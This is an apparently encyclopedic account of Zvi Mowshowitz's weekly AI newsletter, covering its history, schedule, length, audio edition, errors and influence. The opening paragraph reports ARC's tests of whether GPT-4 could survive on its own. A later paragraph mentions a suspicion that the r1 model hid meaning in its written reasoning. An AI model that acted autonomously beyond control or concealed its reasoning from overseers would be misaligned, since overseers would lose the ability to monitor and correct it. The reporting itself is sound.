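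OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of surviving by itself. Mowshowitz objected that nobody should release a model that is only "probably" incapable of this, though he would have accepted "almost certainly". ARC had not been able to give GPT-4 extra training for the task, though others were bound to try this, and OpenAI improved the model after the tests. Wentworth added that the time to stop is before a model can do such things, since users will find ways to make it more capable. Mowshowitz was still pleased with the tests, which he and Christiano, ARC's founder, regarded as practice for later models.

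The same paper gave him better evidence about racing than Sydney had. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to keep GPT-4 from speeding up its competitors, and they recommended waiting another six months and launching quietly. OpenAI doubted that a quiet launch would do much. It had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait the additional six months.

### Bard and the first companion posts

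The fifth issue's main story was Bard, Google's new chatbot. Mowshowitz had written about Bing without access to it, but he was using Bard within three hours of the waiting list opening. He found it fun and, though much weaker than GPT-3.5, good enough to help his eight-year-old son with homework. Google had released a small model so that more people could use it.

Mowshowitz also described a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan that no AI would get As on five of his last six exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had got a D, and three months after the bet GPT-4 got an A. Mowshowitz thought Caplan should have taken the D as a warning, because a machine that can pass at all already has most of the ability it needs to get an A. He also found that many of the questions were close to material GPT-4 had probably read. For example, 20 points were for summarising two well-known economists.

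Mowshowitz gave two of the week's biggest stories their own companion posts instead of covering them in the weekly one. One was a paper in which Microsoft Research claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The other was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. He had reviewed the letter earlier the same day, so the weekly post only links to his review. He had tried a companion post in the week of the second issue, with practical advice for readers who felt a sense of doom, and in the third issue he said he wanted to write them more often.

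### Which headings survived

Several headings from those weeks are still in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, has four that he had already worded the same way in the third issue:

| Subject | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issues 3 and 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday uses | Mundane Utility | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility |
| Fakes and bots | Botpocalypse Soon? | Botpocalypse and Deepfaketown Soon | Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon |
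| Work | They Took Our Jobs! | none | They Took Our Jobs |
| Other news | In Other AI News This Week | In Other News | In Other AI News |

Most of the headings that disappeared were for particular stories, such as "The Once and Future Sydney" and "China has ChatGPT Fever". Issue 197 opens with several paragraphs on the week's main events in place of the second issue's executive summary.

It then begins with two sections, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". The first five issues have only the positive one, and never at the top. In the fifth issue it is number 12. Mowshowitz came closest to the pair in the fourth issue, where he listed what GPT-4 could do and then, under a separate heading, what it could not.

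## How did the series pass a hundred issues, and at what cost?

Mowshowitz has published almost exactly one issue a week. *AI #100* (2025) covers the week of 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model r1 and Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The weekly post normally comes out on a Thursday, so this one probably appeared on 23 January. Issue 165 came out on 23 April 2026 and issue 197 on 3 December 2026, the dates a weekly schedule from 23 January 2025 would give.

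Issue 5 came out on 30 March 2023, exactly 95 weeks before issue 100's probable date, which fits a weekly schedule. Only the first few issues came more slowly, with 37 days between the first and the fifth instead of 28. Mowshowitz might have skipped a week and made it up later, but the dates make that unlikely. In April 2026 he published issue 164 a day late because he used that Thursday to cover the argument over podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Nvidia's chief executive. By December 2026 the AI series had run about eleven months longer than the Covid series.

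### Did the posts get longer?

The issues were long from the start. Mowshowitz warned readers of *AI #1* that "Long Post is Long", and the post has about 107,000 characters, including any readers' comments. Issue 100, published nearly two years later, has about 117,000 on the same measure, an increase of 9 percent. Issue 151, from January 2026, has about 56,000. These counts don't suggest that the weekly post kept growing, though three issues are a small sample and comments may distort the totals.

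These counts exclude the text inside images. For the audio edition of issue 100, the producer wrote out or described the images, bringing the script to 128,000 characters, or roughly 21,000 words. The recording lasts 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer* (DWATV stands for the blog's name).

Some of those words are quotations. In issue 100's section on r1, about three in five words are quoted, mostly from a Twitter user called Janus, who suspected the model of hiding meaning in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz adds short remarks between the quotations. He wrote almost all of the same issue's section on product upgrades himself.

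The growth was in posts other than the weekly one. The directory Pod Engine lists 536 audio episodes on its *Don't Worry About the Vase Podcast* page, from 21 July 2024 to 13 October 2026. That is 4.6 a week, close to the five posts a week that Mowshowitz describes as usual. Another directory, Reletter, listed 417 on its *DWAtV Podcast* page by about mid-May 2026. If both directories count the same things, the rate rose from about 4.4 episodes a week before then to 5.4 afterward.

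### Where the extra news went

One remedy was to split a weekly post into two parts under one number, though this didn't reduce how much Mowshowitz had to write. Issue 121 reached what he called his soft limit in June 2025, so he published it over two days. He said he didn't want to make a habit of this and would "once again" raise the bar for what he included. He still split issue 131 ten weeks later and issue 132 the week after that. In February 2026 he split issue 156, wrote that "even for me, this pace is unsustainable", and promised again to raise the bar.

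Moving a whole subject out of the weekly post had a larger effect. By *AI #151*, a large part of the post had for weeks been news of two Anthropic products: Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, and Cowork, a related agent for other computer work. Mowshowitz moved this coverage to separate updates, which he thought "might even be weekly". Eight had appeared by early May, about one every two weeks. The move may partly explain why issue 151 is so short.

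He covers the biggest events in companion posts. He published a post on each of the 12 weekdays from 9 to 24 April 2026, and only two were weekly posts. Six were about new Anthropic models, three on Claude Mythos and three on Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 posts covered the model card (Anthropic's own report on the model's tests and safety), what the model could do, and model welfare, the question of whether an AI can be treated well or badly.

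Companion posts can also be long, so readers may have a lot to read even in a week when the numbered post is short. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Zvi, 2026), which covers the dismissal of three employees who said they had lost their jobs for speaking up about safety, runs to more than 44 minutes of audio.

The weekly post has become partly a guide to Mowshowitz's other posts. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with three sections headed "Briefly on", each linking to a full post. Some readers may prefer the full posts. In the April archive, his post on the Nvidia interview had 112 likes and the next day's weekly post had 62. Likes are a crude measure, though, and many people had been arguing about that interview.

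### Money and the audio edition

Paid subscriptions are voluntary, and Mowshowitz also offers consulting and commissioned posts. On the about page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he lists his consulting rate as $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 for non-commercial projects that he thinks clearly do good. He says he can generally write a post in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, but research takes longer.

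Mowshowitz turns down jobs that he expects to do more harm than good. But he also calls himself a journalist, and few newspapers would let a reporter write on commission for a private client. He told readers that his post on Yudkowsky's list had anonymous sponsors, but he doesn't promise in his published rules to label commissioned posts, so readers have to trust him to do it.

Someone who goes by Askwho produces the audio edition, giving each person quoted a separate computer-generated voice and transcribing the text in images. Askwho calls the voices "shockingly expensive" and asks listeners to support Mowshowitz first, then help pay for the voices. One listener to issue 100 called the podcast a primary way of following the posts. Another wanted chapters that matched the sections, and by 2026 the episodes came with lists of timestamps. Pod Engine found only 26 ratings for the podcast on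 Apple and Spotify, which suggests a small audience, though most listeners never rate anything.

### Four days off

In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers on Thursday 19 November that he was finally taking "a real vacation day" and was probably on a flight to Las Vegas. He would be away until Sunday, "definitely not to write", but had queued posts to appear while he was gone. Vacations were rare enough that he had a question about this one on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events.

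During those days Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote on Thanksgiving that he was immensely thankful for the vacation and wondered whether he would ever dare take another. He called that week's post "unusually large", but he had not yet reviewed what OpenAI's new models could do and thought Google's new Neon model deserved more attention than he had given it.

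A week later Mowshowitz was back on "the full seven-day schedule" and still behind. In issue 197, he linked to five other posts from that week, including one on charitable giving and a monthly roundup of subjects other than AI. He put off a paper on AI rights until the following week.

These remarks come from an exceptionally busy month, so they may overstate his normal workload. But he was short of time long before that. In issue 100 he postponed covering an alignment paper for lack of time and admitted he still owed readers a review of one of OpenAI's safety methods. In December 2025 he hoped for a quiet month of family and films, if no company released a major model. He now has very little slack by the standard of his own essay on the subject.

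### Errors

Besides the speed premium, Mowshowitz cites the cost of checking and his wish to keep the blog free as reasons he can't fully check everything. He expects some errors of fact and logic, and writes that "I am not sure if I currently commit too many or too few". Readers can't tell from this candid admission how often he is wrong.

Mowshowitz tries to show how much he has checked. When Janus suggested that r1's answers got worse without its written reasoning, Mowshowitz noted that a few people had said so but that he hadn't checked this himself.

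Mowshowitz sometimes checks a claim with a small experiment. Robin Hanson had shared a report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 46 percent on a test of historical knowledge, "not much higher than random guessing". Gwern pointed out that guessing would give 25 percent. Mowshowitz picked one of the sample questions at random, about whether leasing existed in a state called Funan II between 540 and 640. One AI system replied that nobody knew, another gave a guess that leasing was absent, and a third replied that the question was too obscure to answer. The official answer rested on an inscription about land given to a temple, which he thought was thin evidence. He agreed with Gwern that most historians would have no idea. The check was sensible and gave good reason to doubt that question, but it wasn't enough to discredit the whole test.

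A quick reader can still find real faults. In issue 151 Mowshowitz criticised a forecast that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years. The economist had assumed that AI would apply to 20 percent of tasks, that labour made up 57 percent of their cost, and that productivity in those tasks would rise by 175 percent. Multiplying the three gives 20 percent. Mowshowitz objected that AI would soon apply to more tasks and would replace other costs besides labour. He also saw no reason for those tasks to keep the same share of all work once they became so much cheaper. He could make these objections without repeating the research because each concerns an assumption.

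His handling of quotations is harder to defend. He shortens them, fixes typos and rearranges paragraphs, usually without marking the changes, although he says he uses an ellipsis for cuts. He advises readers to check the original where it matters, which could mean opening a dozen links in a section that is mostly quotation.

Readers catch some of his mistakes. In issue 156 he shared a video of a well-known meme that an AI had supposedly made from a one-line request. A LessWrong reader replied that the meme was at least three years old and that somebody had probably given the model the individual frames. Mowshowitz had also written that anyone who didn't find AI useful by then had "a you problem". A state government employee disagreed, replying that the office computers blocked every AI site and that the agency had spent two years failing to get permission for one standard tool.

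Other slips are trivial. He headed his monthly roundup for April 2026 "April 2025".

### Too much to read

One reader, who had followed the blog since the early Covid posts and thanked Mowshowitz warmly for it, had given up on reading every post. The reader called the AI roundups "massive" but blamed the subject more than the writer.

The length of his posts has also become a joke on LessWrong. In a discussion of *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong*, someone calculated that the site's top ten posts from the previous 24 hours averaged 2,581 words, and added "God damn it Zvi". The top ten posts on Hacker News, a technology site, averaged 2,876 words, so LessWrong's were slightly shorter even with his included.

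Mowshowitz agrees that there is too much for most people. He tells new subscribers "Do not be afraid to make cuts", and in the table of contents he puts the most important sections in bold and those that readers can safely skip in italics. In issue 196, six of the 31 sections are in bold. He marked one recurring section, "People Just Say Things", as skippable in issues 194, 195 and 196 but kept writing it. The system suits regular readers who trust his choices, but newcomers have to rely on those choices before they can judge them. He has also prepared a talk on keeping up with AI on a limited time budget, for a conference in Washington in November 2026.

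The schedule has also changed what he writes. He is sad to have "gotten away from writing such evergreen posts" as his early essays, and could name only two newer ones to add to his list of the best. His AI posts age quickly. In 2023 he recommended his analysis of President Biden's executive order on AI, an order he considered the most important American government action on the subject. By issue 100 he was reporting that Trump had repealed the order. He thinks many sections of old weekly posts are still worth reading, but someone would have to go through all the posts to find them, and he hasn't yet found a way to do that.

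### Readership and influence

In June 2026, Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase* page listed the blog as 99th and 95th in two Substack charts. These rankings suggest that the blog has a large following for something so long and specialised, though they don't show how many subscribers it has and leave out people who read the posts on WordPress or LessWrong.

The Cognitive Revolution's notes to *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz* call Mowshowitz "an information hyperprocessor" whose summaries help educated people keep up. 80,000 Hours introduced him in a 2024 interview as a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine". Podcast hosts have reason to flatter their guests, so repeat invitations are better evidence that they find him useful. *Is o3 AGI?* was his ninth appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, a record for the show.

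Mowshowitz claims influence as well as readers. He says his account of the November 2023 struggle over OpenAI's board was "widely linked as the best explanation of events". In issue 196 he was thankful that many people listened to his advice "in both public and private", and that others trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in.

The claim about money is the more specific of the two. He is a recommender for Lightcone Commons, which he suggests to people who have a lot to give but no time to choose recipients, so he has a definite role in where donations go, though he names no sums. His private advice is much harder to assess because he promises confidentiality to anyone who asks, even after they have spoken. His readers may therefore never find out if he has changed a powerful person's mind.
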